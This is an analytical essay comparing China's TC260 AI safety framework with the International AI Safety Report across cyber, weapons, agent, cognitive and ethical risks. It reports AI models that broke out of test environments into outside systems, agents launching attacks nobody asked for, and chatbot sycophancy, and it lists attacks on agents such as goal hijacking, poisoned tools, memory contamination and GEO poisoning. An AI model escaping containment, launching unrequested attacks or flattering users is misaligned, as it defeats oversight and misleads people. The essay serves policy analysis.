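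The item on inaccurate personal information covers factual errors a model makes about a person. The Report would call these errors hallucinations. TC260 lists them separately under data because they affect the person's rights.

One addition is an item on safety mechanisms, by which TC260 means the training and controls that are supposed to stop a model from producing harmful output. TC260 criticises these mechanisms in both closed and open models. The developer of a closed model keeps it on its own servers and designs the mechanisms alone. The rules are opaque, outsiders can hardly check them, users cannot adjust them, and they distinguish poorly between situations. Users of an open model can remove the mechanisms, and the developer has no way to update every copy.

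The Carnegie Endowment (2025) called Version 2.0 the first authoritative Chinese discussion of risks from open-weight models, and linked the new attention to how quickly Chinese developers were releasing them. One concern in Version 2.0 was that a defect in a base model would spread to every product built on it. Version 1.0 classified a similar item, on security flaws that pass from one model to another, as an application risk.

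The International AI Safety Report makes the same points about open models in its chapter on risk management. Nobody can recall an open model after its release, its safeguards are easier to remove, and its use is harder to monitor. The report also notes the benefits for researchers and companies with few resources. On closed models, it shares TC260's concern about secrecy and adds that developers differ widely in how much they disclose about their safeguards. TC260's complaint that users cannot adjust the mechanisms is harder to reconcile with the rest of its item, which treats too little user control as a defect of closed models and too much as a defect of open ones without indicating how much control users should have.

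## Cyberspace and real-world risks compared with malicious use

TC260's application class corresponds most naturally to malicious use in the Report, but it is broader because it covers harm from AI use in general. Both classes include cyberattacks and weapons, their most serious entries. TC260's class also includes harm from using AI carelessly or relying on a system that fails.

### Three kinds of wrong use and one test of intent

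In version 1.0, TC260 traces application risks to "misuse, abuse, and malicious use". The Chinese text of version 3.0 uses the words *wuyong* (误用), meaning use by mistake, *lanyong* (滥用), meaning excessive or improper use, and *eyong* (恶用), meaning use for an evil purpose. TC260 introduces the words without defining them, so these translations follow the ordinary meaning of the characters.

Suppose a clinic, an employer and a blackmailer all use the same general-purpose model. The clinic's receptionist uses it to translate dosage instructions, although the provider warns against medical use. The employer uses it to read staff emails and find out who is thinking of leaving. The blackmailer uses it to search stolen emails for secrets. These are examples of *wuyong*, *lanyong* and *eyong*, respectively, and TC260 would count all three as application risks.

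The Report's only test for malicious use is whether somebody set out to cause harm with AI, which the blackmailer did. The receptionist's case is a malfunction if the model mistranslates a dose, but if the translation is right there may be no harm to classify. The employer's case is harder to place, because he wants information and may not think he is harming anyone. It would fit the privacy section of the 2025 edition, under systemic risks, but the 2026 edition has no obvious place for it.

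Chinese writers do not strictly distinguish the three words. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (2026) uses *lanyong* in the title of its essay collection on AI and non-state groups, *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响*, for what terrorists and transnational criminal gangs might do with AI. China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, used the same word for hostile forces that spread political rumours with deepfakes, according to *國安部長撰文列舉AI「6大風險」 包括影響政治安全及大規模洩密*, a report by the Hong Kong news outlet HK01 on an article he wrote. Both harms are deliberate, so *eyong* would have fitted at least as well.

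TC260 does not sort its list by the three words either. In the English text of version 1.0, the heading of the item on weapons uses "misuse" and the paragraph below it attributes the risk to "improper use or abuse", although anyone who builds a chemical weapon with AI is plainly acting with malice. The translation can also mislead English readers, because "misuse" in English writing on AI safety normally means deliberate harm, almost the opposite of *wuyong*.

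Intent helps a court decide whom to punish, but it is less useful to a company that runs a chatbot, because the company sees the request and can only guess at the motive. A security team testing its own staff with a fake phishing email types much the same request as a criminal. TC260's engineers can classify a risk without determining intent, but the resulting category contains cases that need quite different remedies.

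### Codes for seven items

The table covers four of the five items in the cyberspace group of Framework 1.0 and all three in the real-world group. The remaining cyberspace item, on information and content safety, includes ideological security and belongs with the risks that appear in only one scheme.

| Item in Framework 1.0 | Closest matter in the Report | Class in the Report | Code | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
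| **Cyberspace** | | | | |
| Confusing facts, misleading users, bypassing authentication | 2026: AI-generated content and criminal activity | Malicious use | Overlapping | Faked voices and faces are common to both; TC260 adds people who do not know they are talking to a machine |
| Leaks through improper use | 2025: privacy | Systemic | Unmatched, doubtful | TC260 is concerned with business and official secrets; the nearest section is about personal data |
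| Abuse for cyberattacks | 2026: cyberattacks | Malicious use | Equal | Both cover the use of AI to find weaknesses, write malicious code and deceive people |
| Flaws passed on by model reuse | 2025: market concentration and single points of failure | Systemic | Overlapping | In both, one flaw affects many products, but it spreads differently |
| **Real world** | | | | |
| Economic and social security | 2026: reliability | Malfunctions | Overlapping | Wrong decisions are common to both; TC260 adds outside attacks and improper use |
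| Illegal and criminal activities | 2026: AI-generated content and criminal activity | Malicious use | Overlapping | Both concern criminals, but mostly different crimes |
| Dual-use items and technologies | 2026: biological and chemical risks; cyberattacks | Malicious use | Contained; overlapping | The Report's section on biological and chemical risks lies inside TC260's item, which also covers nuclear weapons, missiles and cyber weapons |

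Of the seven items, one is equivalent to a section of the International AI Safety Report, one contains a section, four overlap with sections and one has no match. Four of the seven correspond to malicious use, two to systemic risks (one of them only under a generous reading) and one to malfunctions. TC260's "application risk" therefore includes more than malicious use.

The overlap on crime is small. TC260 worries that AI will teach criminal techniques, help conceal offences and produce criminal tools, while the International AI Safety Report concentrates on crimes in which AI-generated content itself causes the harm. If someone asks a chatbot how to launder the proceeds of a voice-cloning fraud, only the fraud is clearly within the Report's section.

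The item on authentication also covers cases without bad intent. For example, a website operator may forget to label its chatbot, and a customer may misjudge the advice because she thinks a person wrote it. This case does not fit clearly under any of the eight topics in the 2026 Report.

### A crash and a chemical weapon

The real-world group shows most clearly that the classes cut across each other.

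Suppose a driverless taxi mistakes the side of a white lorry for open road and hits it. TC260 covers this under economic and social security, where it names self-driving and automated medical diagnosis as examples and lists hallucinations, wrong decisions, degraded performance and interruptions as causes. If the taxi ran on general-purpose AI, the Report would class the crash as a malfunction rather than malicious use, because nobody intended it.

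If a man asks a chatbot how to make a nerve agent at home and it gives him workable instructions, this would count as malicious use in the Report. TC260 covers it two items further down the same group. The chatbot may have worked as well for him as it does for a chemistry student, and it did what he wanted.

Both events are real-world risks in 1.0 because the harm happens outside the computer. This grouping is useful to emergency services, which care more about a collision or a gas cloud than about a programmer's mistake, but the two events need different remedies. Of TC260's two measures for this group, a limit on the service would help with both events, because it could keep the taxi off the road in heavy rain and weapons chemistry out of a general chatbot. Tracing where the system ends up helps only against the weapon. If the taxi crashes in conditions it should have handled, the relevant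 measure is a more robust model, which TC260 lists under inherent risks.

The item on economic and social security blurs the line further by naming two causes, improper use and external attacks. Sleeping at the wheel of a car that needs supervision is improper use, and altering a road sign to mislead the car is an external attack. The Report's classes have no settled place for attacks on AI systems, including this one. The English text also lists "loss of control" among the consequences, next to degraded performance and interruption. Given those neighboring terms, it seems to mean that a machine stops responding to its operator, which is much less serious than humanity losing control of advanced AI.

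### Harm without a malicious user or a malfunction

Some of TC260's application risks involve no bad intent and no faulty system. The clearest example is an information leak through improper use. Suppose an engineer pastes code from her company's unreleased software into a public chatbot to find a bug. The chatbot finds it, as both its developer and the engineer intended. But the code is now on another company's servers, where the provider's staff might see it, an intruder might steal it, or the provider might use it to train a later model.

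TC260 describes this risk for staff of government agencies and enterprises, who may disclose work secrets, business secrets and other sensitive data. It is a clear case of *wuyong*. The Report's three classes leave it out:

- The engineer did not intend harm, so it is not malicious use.
- The chatbot gave the right answer, so it is not a malfunction.
- One engineer's mistake is not an effect of wide use across society, so it is hardly a systemic risk.

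The last point would change if many people made the same mistake, and Chen Yixin is concerned about the total outflow of data from the country. According to HK01, his article lists six major risks, one of which is that AI enlarges the scale of espionage and leaks, partly because some Chinese users process sensitive information with foreign AI products. The nearest counterpart is the Report's 2025 section on privacy. The item would overlap with that section if the pasted material were a hospital's patient records, but not if it were source code or a draft budget, so the table lists it as "unmatched, doubtful".

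TC260's measures for cyberspace risks guard against tampering and outputs that leak information, so they would not help with what the engineer typed in. A company would do better to block public chatbots on office computers or run an approved model on its own servers.

AI agents make careless use harder to notice. In May, Xinhua's *China accelerates AI agent governance amid emerging security risks* quoted Liang Hongwei, a technical expert at Alibaba Cloud, warning that companies lose control over security and data exposure when employees run OpenClaw, an open-source agent, at work without supervision. He recommended running such agents in the cloud under strict rules. An employee who gives an agent access to her files, rather than pasting a chosen document into a chatbot, may not know which files it will open or send elsewhere. If the agent sends out a file that the task did not require,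 the Report could treat that as a malfunction. If the task did require it, she is in the same position as the engineer.

Model reuse can also spread flaws without a malicious user. For example, a company might download a foundation model (a large model that others can adapt) and fine-tune it on its own records to answer customers' questions. If the original model has a security flaw, the company's version may inherit it, as may every other product built on the same base.

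The 2025 edition's section on single points of failure covers a similar risk, but the remedy differs. The developer of a hosted model can correct it for all customers at once, whereas companies that have made their own adapted copies must each repair them, and some will not know that they need to. This difference gave TC260 a reason to keep this item apart from ordinary software flaws.

### Cyberattacks

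Cyberattacks are the only subject in this group whose scope the two schemes agree on. TC260's item in version 1.0 lists finding and exploiting vulnerabilities (weaknesses in software that an intruder can use), cracking passwords, writing malicious code, sending phishing emails, scanning networks and social engineering. It concludes that AI lowers the threshold for attackers and makes protection harder, but offers no measurements for either claim.

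In the International AI Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues give some evidence that AI can aid cyberattacks. In one competition, an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, which put it in the top 5% of more than 400 teams, most of them human. A real intrusion differs from a competition because the attacker has to avoid detection and often does not know what software the victim runs. But criminal groups and state-linked attackers were already using general-purpose AI in their operations, and illicit markets sold ready-made tools to people with little skill. In at least one real intrusion, humans stepped in only at the critical decisions. Bengio and colleagues could not establish that AI had increased the total number or severity of attacks, because it is hard to show what would have happened without it.

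The 2026 edition was written before the strongest current models came out. It reported no attack that was autonomous from start to finish, but that finding is now out of date, since TC260 mentions models that broke out of test environments and entered real outside systems. Chen Yixin's article names two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs that attack and defence are becoming fully automated, with AI on both sides. HK01's account gives no measurements to support this, and Chen, as a security minister, has reasons to stress foreign threats. Still, he and TC260 are describing a change that happened after the Report was written.

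In version 3.0, TC260 replaced the single item with a heading on effects on cybersecurity. One item under it covers the spread of attack capability. Attackers can now carry out complex attacks by giving instructions in everyday language, and they may build and pass on autonomous cyber weapons. Version 1.0 had put cyber weapons in the real-world group, beside chemical weapons, so the new heading combines material that used to be in two places. The whole item would fit in the Report's section on cyberattacks.

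A second item gives a more specific cause for defences lagging behind. Much security software blocks a file if it resembles a known malicious sample, or a connection if it breaks a fixed rule. An AI system can rewrite its malicious code for each victim and change tactics when it is blocked, so there may be no earlier sample to compare. TC260 concludes that protection built on static rules, samples and strategies faces a risk of "structural" failure.

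The International AI Safety Report leaves open whether attackers or defenders will gain more from AI, because defenders can also use it to find and repair weaknesses. TC260's item does not quite contradict this, since it is about the weakness of traditional defences, which a company could in principle replace with AI tools that adapt as fast as the attacker. A large bank can probably afford to do so. A town council that has not updated its servers for years is in more danger, whichever side gains more overall.

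TC260 adds that AI develops unevenly, which upsets the balance of security capabilities in cyberspace. It does not specify whether the imbalance is between companies or between countries. Chen's article suggests countries, since he connects the American models with serious dangers to China's critical information infrastructure, such as power and telecommunications networks. The Report's section on cyberattacks has no close equivalent. The 2025 edition's section on the global research divide covers unequal access to AI, but it deals with who can develop the technology, not who can defend a network against it. The item on lagging defence therefore only partly overlaps with the section on cyberattacks.

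The last item under the heading covers agents that launch attacks nobody asked for, which belongs with loss of control.

### Chemical, biological and other weapons

The two documents raise nearly the same concern about weapons. TC260 warns that AI could greatly reduce the skill that non-experts need to "design, synthesize, acquire, and use" nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. Bengio and colleagues also consider novices, but they ask how much current systems actually help them.

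General-purpose models can supply details about dangerous pathogens and expert-level laboratory instructions. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, a model outperformed 94% of specialists at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures. In 2025, several developers released new models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon. Those tests did not show that the models would provide such help. An attacker would also need materials, equipment and manual skill, which a written test of laboratory knowledge does not measure.

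TC260 lists designing, making, acquiring and using weapons, but gives no estimate for any of them. The evidence mostly concerns designing and making a weapon, and mainly the parts that someone can learn from text. There is much less evidence on whether AI helps anyone acquire controlled materials or use a finished weapon effectively. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge the uncertainty.

The Report also covers specialised biological tools, which researchers use to predict or design proteins and other molecules. Only 3% of the 375 tools in one survey had any safeguards. These tools are not general-purpose AI in the usual sense, so covering them takes the Report beyond its normal scope and closer to TC260's.

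Neither edition of the Report has a section on nuclear weapons or missiles. One plausible reason is that the main obstacle to building a nuclear weapon is obtaining enriched uranium or plutonium, which a chatbot cannot supply, whereas some biological agents exist in nature. Missiles likewise need specialised engines, materials and test sites. If so, the omission reflects a judgement about where AI adds most danger and does not mean that Bengio and colleagues consider nuclear weapons less harmful.

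TC260's longer list probably comes from export control. Government controls on dual-use items usually cover nuclear, biological and chemical weapons together with the missiles that deliver them. Version 1.0 also requires providers who offer models and algorithms abroad to comply with export controls. A committee using export-control categories would include missiles almost automatically, even without finding that AI makes them easier to build.

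The difference in framing affects the proposed remedies. Export controls check who receives an item and what they do with it, and TC260's demand that providers trace the end use of AI systems works the same way. Tracing can work for a hosted model, where the provider has accounts and records, but it can hardly work for an open-weight model that someone runs privately. Filtering the training data is more promising in that case.

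Chinese specialists also discuss weapons in terms closer to the Report's. The Tsinghua collection classifies the danger by who might cause it. One essay covers terrorists who use highly capable language models, and others cover what China can do at home and whether China and the United States could limit the risk together. The Tsinghua centre held dialogues on the subject in Munich in February 2026 with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a mediation organisation. Brian Tse, who heads Concordia AI, has said that Chinese and American experts mostly agree about AI risks in general and differ in "how risks are framed and prioritised", according to Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*. The two documents are consistent with his view at least on chemical and biological weapons.

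### The heading on AI agents in version 3.0

Version 3.0 lists AI agents first in its application class. Wen Yuheng, a law scholar, told CCTV that the new version pays closer attention to agents because large models have moved beyond answering questions to performing tasks. In English excerpts from the interview, printed in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), he calls the new headings a "structural shift" in governance.

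An agent that books travel for an office can illustrate the four items in the heading. It has a login and a company card, so someone could steal its credentials, or the office could give it access to far more than flights. It plans, so when a manager asks it to "clear Friday", it may cancel her flights when she meant only her meetings. It uses outside tools, so a booking plug-in might return false prices. It also stores information, so it may keep a passport number that it should have deleted.

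TC260 names fourteen specific problems under the four items. The table divides them by whether they need an attacker, a distinction that TC260 does not make.

| Item in 3.0 | Problems that need no attacker | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and permissions | Excessive access | Stolen credentials; impersonation |
| Reasoning and planning | Misread intentions; departure from the planned path | Hijacked goals |
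| Tool calls | Overloaded resources | Hijacked tools; poisoned tools; contaminated responses |
| Memory | Improper retention; distorted memories | Contaminated memories; stolen memories |

None of the fourteen entries under the first heading describes someone using an agent to harm somebody, although the heading belongs to the class that looks most like malicious use. Eight are attacks on the agent, and most of the others are failures that would count as malfunctions under the Report. Excessive access is closer to careless use, because the owner makes the mistake. Some of these placements are debatable, since an attacker can overload a system on purpose and bad data can enter an agent's memory by accident.

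TC260 classes this as an application risk because a model can cancel a flight only after somebody gives it an account, a card and permission to act, which is a decision about use. The boundary with the inherent class is still blurred, because that class includes flaws and backdoors in agents' skills and plug-ins as component risks. A hidden backdoor in a booking plug-in is therefore an inherent risk, but hijacking the plug-in while the agent is working is an application risk, and the office that installed it would probably struggle to tell which had happened.

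The problems TC260 lists are real. According to Xinhua, a Chinese government database recorded 111 vulnerabilities connected with OpenClaw between 14 and 28 April, including faults in access control. Another Chinese centre found many counterfeit OpenClaw skill packages that contained Trojans (malicious programs disguised as useful ones). These cases correspond to TC260's items on permissions and tool calls. The OWASP Foundation, an international organisation for software security, lists goal hijacking and tool misuse among the main threats to agents, so TC260's concerns are not unique to China.

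Version 3.0 also has an appendix on managing agents. According to OhmyNews, it says each agent should have its own identity and the least access its task requires, and a human should approve high-risk operations. When an organisation retires an agent, it should revoke the agent's credentials and clear any processes still running. OhmyNews compares this with how a company hires, authorises and dismisses staff, and concludes that China has redefined agents as members of an organisation instead of tools. The comparison is apt, but the conclusion goes too far, because TC260 put agents in the application class and justifies that whole class by describing AI as a tool that people can misuse.

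In May 2026, three Chinese government bodies issued a policy on agents that requires developers to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour, and leaves final decisions with users. China has since begun to draft a compulsory national safety standard for agents, according to Outlook India, and Tse believes it would be the first in the world.

TC260's mixing of failures and attacks is less of a problem for writing such a standard than for classifying risks. If the travel agent can spend no more than a fixed sum without a manager's approval, the office has some protection whether the agent misread an instruction or a stranger hijacked it. Which of the two happened matters afterwards, when the office has to decide whether to call the software supplier or the police.

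## Cognitive risks compared with manipulation and loss of human autonomy

The third group of application risks in Framework 1.0, which TC260 calls "cognitive risks", concerns what people know and believe. It lists two items, information cocoons and cognitive warfare. The closest material in the Report's 2026 edition is in two sections, one on influence and manipulation, under malicious use, and one on human autonomy, under systemic risks.

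### Information cocoons and cognitive warfare

An information cocoon forms when a service keeps offering people more of what they have already chosen, until they see little else. According to TC260, a service collects information about its users, analyses their needs, preferences and habits, and then sends them "formulaic and tailored" information. The analysis can also cover "mainstream public awareness", so it can profile the population as well as individuals. OhmyNews explains the metaphor as a person winding the thread around himself, because the user's choices and the algorithm's tailoring both help form the cocoon.

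Cognitive warfare is an attempt to change how people in another country think, as a means of conflict between states. TC260 does not define the term but gives examples. AI can make and spread fake news, images, audio and video, spread terrorist and extremist content, and help one country interfere in another's internal affairs. Social media bots could also gain "agenda-setting power", the ability to decide what the public talks about.

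*On challenges of AI to cognitive security and safety* (2023), from a research centre in Zhengzhou and Fudan University in Shanghai, appeared more than a year before TC260 published version 1.0 of its framework. Jia Zifang and Wang Dong (2025), who work on international relations in Beijing, argue that generative AI makes cognitive warfare campaigns more effective because it produces material quickly. They add that this material evolves quickly and pollutes the supply of information for a long time. They expect deeper division between countries and a greater risk of conflict.

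The two items are harder to follow through the later versions. SESEC's summary of version 2.0 mentions cognitive challenges only as something that 1.0 covered. Sheehan and Singer saw growing concern about open-source models and loss of control in the 2025 revision, so TC260 probably made its biggest changes outside the cognitive items. Version 3.0 still names both items, but it is unclear whether they still share a heading.

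Two additions in 3.0 concern the same subject. An item on robots mentions emotional dependence and manipulation, and OhmyNews reports a case study on "GEO poisoning". GEO, or generative engine optimisation, means writing web pages so that AI systems will use them in their answers, and poisoning presumably means doing this with false material. Someone who never uses social media could still receive planted claims by asking a chatbot a question.

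### The evidence on manipulation

The International AI Safety Report defines manipulation as influencing someone to achieve a goal without that person's full awareness or understanding. It contrasts this with rational persuasion, which uses honest arguments and leaves people with beliefs they authentically endorse, but notes that researchers disagree about where to draw the line between the two. The section deals mainly with people who misuse AI to manipulate others. It also covers unintended harm, such as when a product built to hold users' attention reinforces a dangerous belief.

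Most of the evidence comes from experiments that measure how much people agree with a statement before and after they read AI-written text or talk to a chatbot. The table lists six of these experiments that Bengio and colleagues cite, with effects in percentage points. The experiments measured effects differently, so the rows do not form a ranking.

| Subject | Participants | Contact with AI | Effect of AI | Effect of human persuaders |
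|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy issues | 25,982 | Text to read | 9 | 8 |
| Political propaganda | 8,221 | Text to read | 21.2 | 23 |
| Trivia questions | 1,242 | Conversation | 17 | 9 |
| Policy issues | 76,977 | Conversation | 12 | Not measured |
| Belief in conspiracy theories | 2,190 | Conversation of three turns | Fell by 16.5 | Not measured |
| Writing about social media | 1,506 | Five minutes with AI suggestions | 13 | Not measured |

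AI and human writers had about the same effect on people who read their text. The propaganda experiment is the most relevant to cognitive warfare, because it compared AI with real covert propaganda written by people, which AI came close to matching. AI was much more persuasive than people in the conversations about trivia, but few people care deeply about a trivia answer. The study of conspiracy theories tested beliefs that mattered to the participants, and the change persisted two months later, although persuading people out of a conspiracy theory is arguably a benefit.

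There is much less evidence from outside the laboratory. Bengio and colleagues found documented attempts to change political opinions with AI, but little systematic evidence that they were widespread or worked better than human-made content. AI companies that investigated influence operations found little sign that people had shared the material widely. Only about 1% of the content flagged as misleading on social media was classified as AI-generated. One explanation is that reaching people with a message often costs more than writing it. People also change their minds less easily when they have something to lose by being wrong, or when they hear competing views.

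TC260's sentence about bots concerns how easily content can be distributed. A network of automated accounts can push a story into many feeds at once, whoever wrote it. The laboratory studies don't test this step because the researchers deliver the text to every participant.

Detection of AI-generated content, TC260's remedy for cognitive warfare, has so far been unreliable. One study that Bengio and colleagues cite found that detection tools did about 50% worse on real-world deepfakes than on the usual test sets. In another, warning labels raised the share of AI-generated videos that people recognised from 10.7% to only 21.6%. Labelling content as AI-generated has also not proven effective at reducing manipulation.

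### The evidence on autonomy

The section on human autonomy focuses on the affected person, who can lose autonomy without being manipulated by anyone. The International AI Safety Report describes autonomy as the effective ability to set goals that reflect one's own values and to act on them. This requires authenticity (the values are one's own) and agency (the freedom and ability to carry out a choice). Both depend on competence, which includes understanding and planning.

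In one clinical study, doctors' ability to detect tumours without AI fell by about 6% after they had worked with AI support for three months. A separate study of 666 people linked heavier use of AI tools to lower critical thinking scores. That result is weaker, because the participants assessed themselves and the link does not show that AI use lowered the scores.

Automation bias is the tendency to trust an automated output and discount evidence against it. In a randomised experiment, 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions, some of them wrong. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, or when they already thought well of AI. A feature that saves time may therefore also leave more errors uncorrected, although the bias varies with the task and how accountable people are for the result.

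The rest of the section is mostly about emotional dependence. OpenAI reported that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of heightened attachment to it. That would be about a million people, based on the 700 million weekly users that Bengio and colleagues give. Some services offering AI companions, which are chatbots designed for emotional or intimate conversation, have tens of millions of users. In a survey of 404 regular users, the most common reasons for continuing were enjoyment and curiosity.

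Some studies of AI companions found that heavy users were lonelier and saw other people less, while others found that chatbots reduced loneliness or had no measurable effect on dependence. Vulnerable people tend to use AI more heavily, so a link between heavy use and distress may partly reflect their existing vulnerability.

The International AI Safety Report places its section on human autonomy under systemic risks, but nearly all of the section's evidence concerns individuals. Bengio and colleagues discuss the possibility that many small losses of autonomy could together damage institutions, but call it highly speculative.

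### Why neither item equals a section

| Item in Framework 1.0 | Closest matter in the Report | Class in the Report | Code | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information cocoons | 2026: human autonomy | Systemic | Overlapping, doubtful | Both cover information that distorts how people form beliefs; TC260 adds profiling and feeds, and the Report adds skills, automation bias and dependence |
| Cognitive warfare | 2026: influence and manipulation | Malicious use | Overlapping | Both cover AI content that people use to change political opinions; TC260 adds sovereignty and social order, and the Report adds scams, selling and unintended influence |

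The code for cognitive warfare is fairly secure. PromptRiskDB's *Cognitive risks (Risks of usage in launching cognitive warfare)*, an entry in a database of AI risks, also classes the item under malicious actors, in a group on disinformation and influence at scale. But the entry is only partial support, because it quotes the item without its sentence on bots, which names no hostile actor. The 2025 edition's heading, "manipulation of public opinion", seems closer to TC260's concern, but the two still would not be equivalent, because the item also covers spreading content about organised crime.

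The main difference is that TC260 is concerned with harm to a state or a society, while the experiments measure changes in individuals' beliefs. Effects on individuals and effects on a society are hard to infer from each other. A campaign that changes the vote of one person in a hundred could decide a close referendum, but that effect would probably be too small to detect in an experiment with a thousand participants. A message that moves people by 20 points in a laboratory may have no effect on a country if hardly anyone there sees it.

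Information cocoons are harder to code. The feeds on news and video apps come largely from recommendation systems, which usually only rank existing content for each user, so they are mostly outside the Report's scope. If the Framework's item is plainly about such narrow AI, the code should be "unmatched".

The code is "overlapping" because general-purpose chatbots can produce a similar harm. Bengio and colleagues discuss sycophancy, the tendency of a model to give answers that fit the user's stated preferences instead of the facts. A man who tells a chatbot his opinion of immigrants every day, and is always told he has a point, is in something like an information cocoon. They also list the role of AI systems that distribute content, such as social media platforms, as a subject for further research.

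Studies of personalisation do not settle how harmful information cocoons are, because they tested how well tailored arguments persuade. Some found that tailoring an argument to the reader made it about 3 percentage points more persuasive, and others found a small effect or none. A cocoon leaves information out, so a reader can end up with a distorted picture even if each article is accurate and no more persuasive than usual.

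### A campaign, a feed and a companion

If a government used thousands of automated accounts to post AI-written articles in a neighbouring country before a referendum, TC260 would class the campaign as cognitive warfare, and the Report would class it as malicious use, under influence and manipulation. These categories match fairly well, but the two schemes could still lead to different judgements of how serious the campaign was. If the posts reached few voters and changed nobody's mind, the campaign would still interfere with sovereignty, but it would not cause the kind of harm that the experiments measure.

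The campaign might also use only true stories. In *AI-powered cognitive warfare demands a new defence of public trust*, Kumar (2026) argues that modern operations increasingly amplify existing quarrels instead of inventing falsehoods. Fact-checkers have nothing to disprove in such a campaign, because the distortion comes from how often people see a story. The campaign would fit TC260's sentence on agenda-setting, though not TC260's examples of fake news. The Report's definition of manipulation could cover it too, because voters would not know that a foreign government had chosen what they saw.

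Suppose a woman reads a few articles about burglaries on a news app. The app recommends more, and after some months, most of her news is about crime and she thinks her town is far more dangerous than it is. TC260 would call this an information cocoon. Nobody meant to harm her and the software worked as its developer intended, so this case is neither malicious use nor a malfunction. The Report's section on autonomy describes her loss quite well, but the app only ranks articles that journalists wrote, so it is probably outside the Report's scope.

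If the app replaced the list of articles with a morning summary written by a general-purpose model, the case would then fall within the Report's scope, even though she would be reading about the same burglaries. TC260's item would cover both versions.

A companion chatbot produces the opposite result. A widower talks to one every evening, gradually stops seeing his friends, and is distraught when the service closes for a week. The Report covers this under autonomy. Its section on manipulation also mentions companion apps that developers have optimised for engagement, so both sections could apply if the chatbot pleaded with him whenever he tried to log off. It is doubtful that this would be malicious use, because the company wants his subscription and may not think of it as harm.

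Framework 1.0 has no clear place for the widower's case, so its cognitive heading is narrower than its name suggests. His problem is not a narrow supply of news, and no state is trying to change his opinions. The item on misleading users does not fit either, because he knows he is talking to a machine.

### Should harms to belief have their own heading?

The best reason for a separate heading is that intended and unintended harms to belief are connected. Kumar points out that platforms introduced recommendation feeds to keep people engaged, not to aid information warfare. But outrage holds attention, so a hostile campaign can use the same feeds with little extra effort. A reader in a cocoon of crime news would be an easy target for a foreign campaign about crime. The Report's classes separate the feed from the campaign, if they cover the feed at all.

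The Report also cites an experiment in which 1,506 people wrote with AI suggestions, using it as an example of persuasion in the section on manipulation and of automation bias in the section on autonomy. Fewer than 30% of the participants noticed that the AI was biased. Classifying the result by intent would require knowing why the suggestions were biased, which a user in the same position could not find out.

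Other organisations divide the subject differently. Şimşek (2026), in a background paper for the Partnership for Information and Democracy, groups chatbots' role as gatekeepers of information with influence and manipulation. The Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence's *Preliminary Report* (2026), written for UN member states, separates information and democracy from autonomy and child safety. Google DeepMind sorts risks by what a model can do and, according to Digital Watch's *Google DeepMind updates AI safety framework for advanced risks*, has set a threshold for models that could systematically influence beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations.

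The objection to a category for cognitive risks is that somebody has to decide which beliefs are harmful, and a government may choose the ones it dislikes. TC260's entry includes interference with "social order", which could be read to cover a protest. Under its first measure against these risks, developers should identify "unexpected, untruthful, and inaccurate outputs" and regulate them under the law. TC260 may have meant only faulty outputs, but the wording could also cover outputs that are unexpected but true.

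An article in the Chinese journal Digital Economy (2026) uses similar language, treating AI as a threat to "public-opinion security" and listing ideological infiltration beside data poisoning and rumours. *Cuộc chiến bảo vệ nhận thức và niềm tin của cộng đồng*, an article in the Vietnamese newspaper Sài Gòn Giải Phóng, describes "cognitive security" as a shield for the nation's ideological foundation and cites a general on the importance of the press in guiding public opinion. A government that removes unwelcome views to protect people's minds also narrows what they see, which is the harm that TC260 attributes to cocoons.

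The Report cannot avoid the problem either. It acknowledges that training models to be truthful requires developers to define truth, and that monitoring for manipulation requires a definition of manipulation. But its definition depends on how someone influences people, while TC260's item depends more on what the content is and what it disturbs. If a foreign foundation published accurate articles under its own name opposing a government's pension reform, readers would know who was speaking and could weigh the arguments. This would be rational persuasion in the Report's terms, but an official applying TC260's item could call it interference in internal affairs.

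A better reply is to define the heading around the person. The Centre for Future Generations' *How the effects of AI systems compound in people and society* uses the term "cognitive integrity" for the capacity to think, decide and act autonomously. This definition covers the woman with the news app and the widower, and it gives a government no interest of its own to protect. The Centre's *Why we turn to AI systems* adds that safeguards for children are too narrow, because the vulnerabilities do not disappear when people become adults. The definition fits a foreign campaign less neatly, since part of that harm falls on a country's collective decision, though each voter who was deceived about the source also has an individual complaint.

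The objection also applies much more to cognitive warfare than to information cocoons. TC260 recommends strict limits on AI systems that use people's queries to profile their identity, preferences and "personal mindset" as a measure against cocoons. These limits restrict what a company may learn about its users without removing anyone's speech. A government could adopt them without accepting the item on cognitive warfare, although they would protect people less if its own agencies were exempt.

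A narrower term, such as "false information", may be more useful for work between countries. A June 2026 collection from Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy includes an essay on possible cooperation between China and the United States on AI and false information. The two governments could sometimes check together whether a video is genuine, but they would have more trouble agreeing on whether either was waging cognitive warfare.

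## Ethical and derivative risks compared with systemic risks

The last group of application risks in Framework 1.0, "ethical risks", contains three items: discrimination and a widening "intelligence divide", disruption of the traditional social order, and AI becoming uncontrollable, which belongs under loss of control. In 2025 TC260 moved this material into a new class, derivative risks, and expanded it. The nearest class in the Report is systemic risks, which Bengio and colleagues cut from six topics to two.

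### What "ethical" covered in 2024

In TC260's account, someone uses AI to collect and analyse people's behaviour, social and economic status and personality, sorts them into labelled groups, and treats the groups differently, which results in "systematical and structural" discrimination. An insurer could contribute to this by buying profiles of its customers and charging more to those the software labels as poor and impulsive. The software would work as the insurer wanted, whereas the inherent risk of bias is a fault in the model or its data.

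In the same item, TC260 devotes one sentence to the intelligence divide, predicting that it will grow "among regions". TC260 does not define "intelligence divide" or say which regions it means. They could be countries, or parts of one country, such as Shanghai and a poor inland province.

According to the item on social order, AI changes the tools and relations of production, which speeds up the rebuilding of traditional industries. People then think differently about employment, fertility and education, and the traditional social order becomes less stable. "Relations of production" is a Marxist term for who owns the means of work, who works for whom and how they divide the proceeds. In 1.0, TC260 mentions employment only as a subject on which views may change, and does not mention job losses. Sheehan and Singer call this reference to labour "brief and ambiguous".

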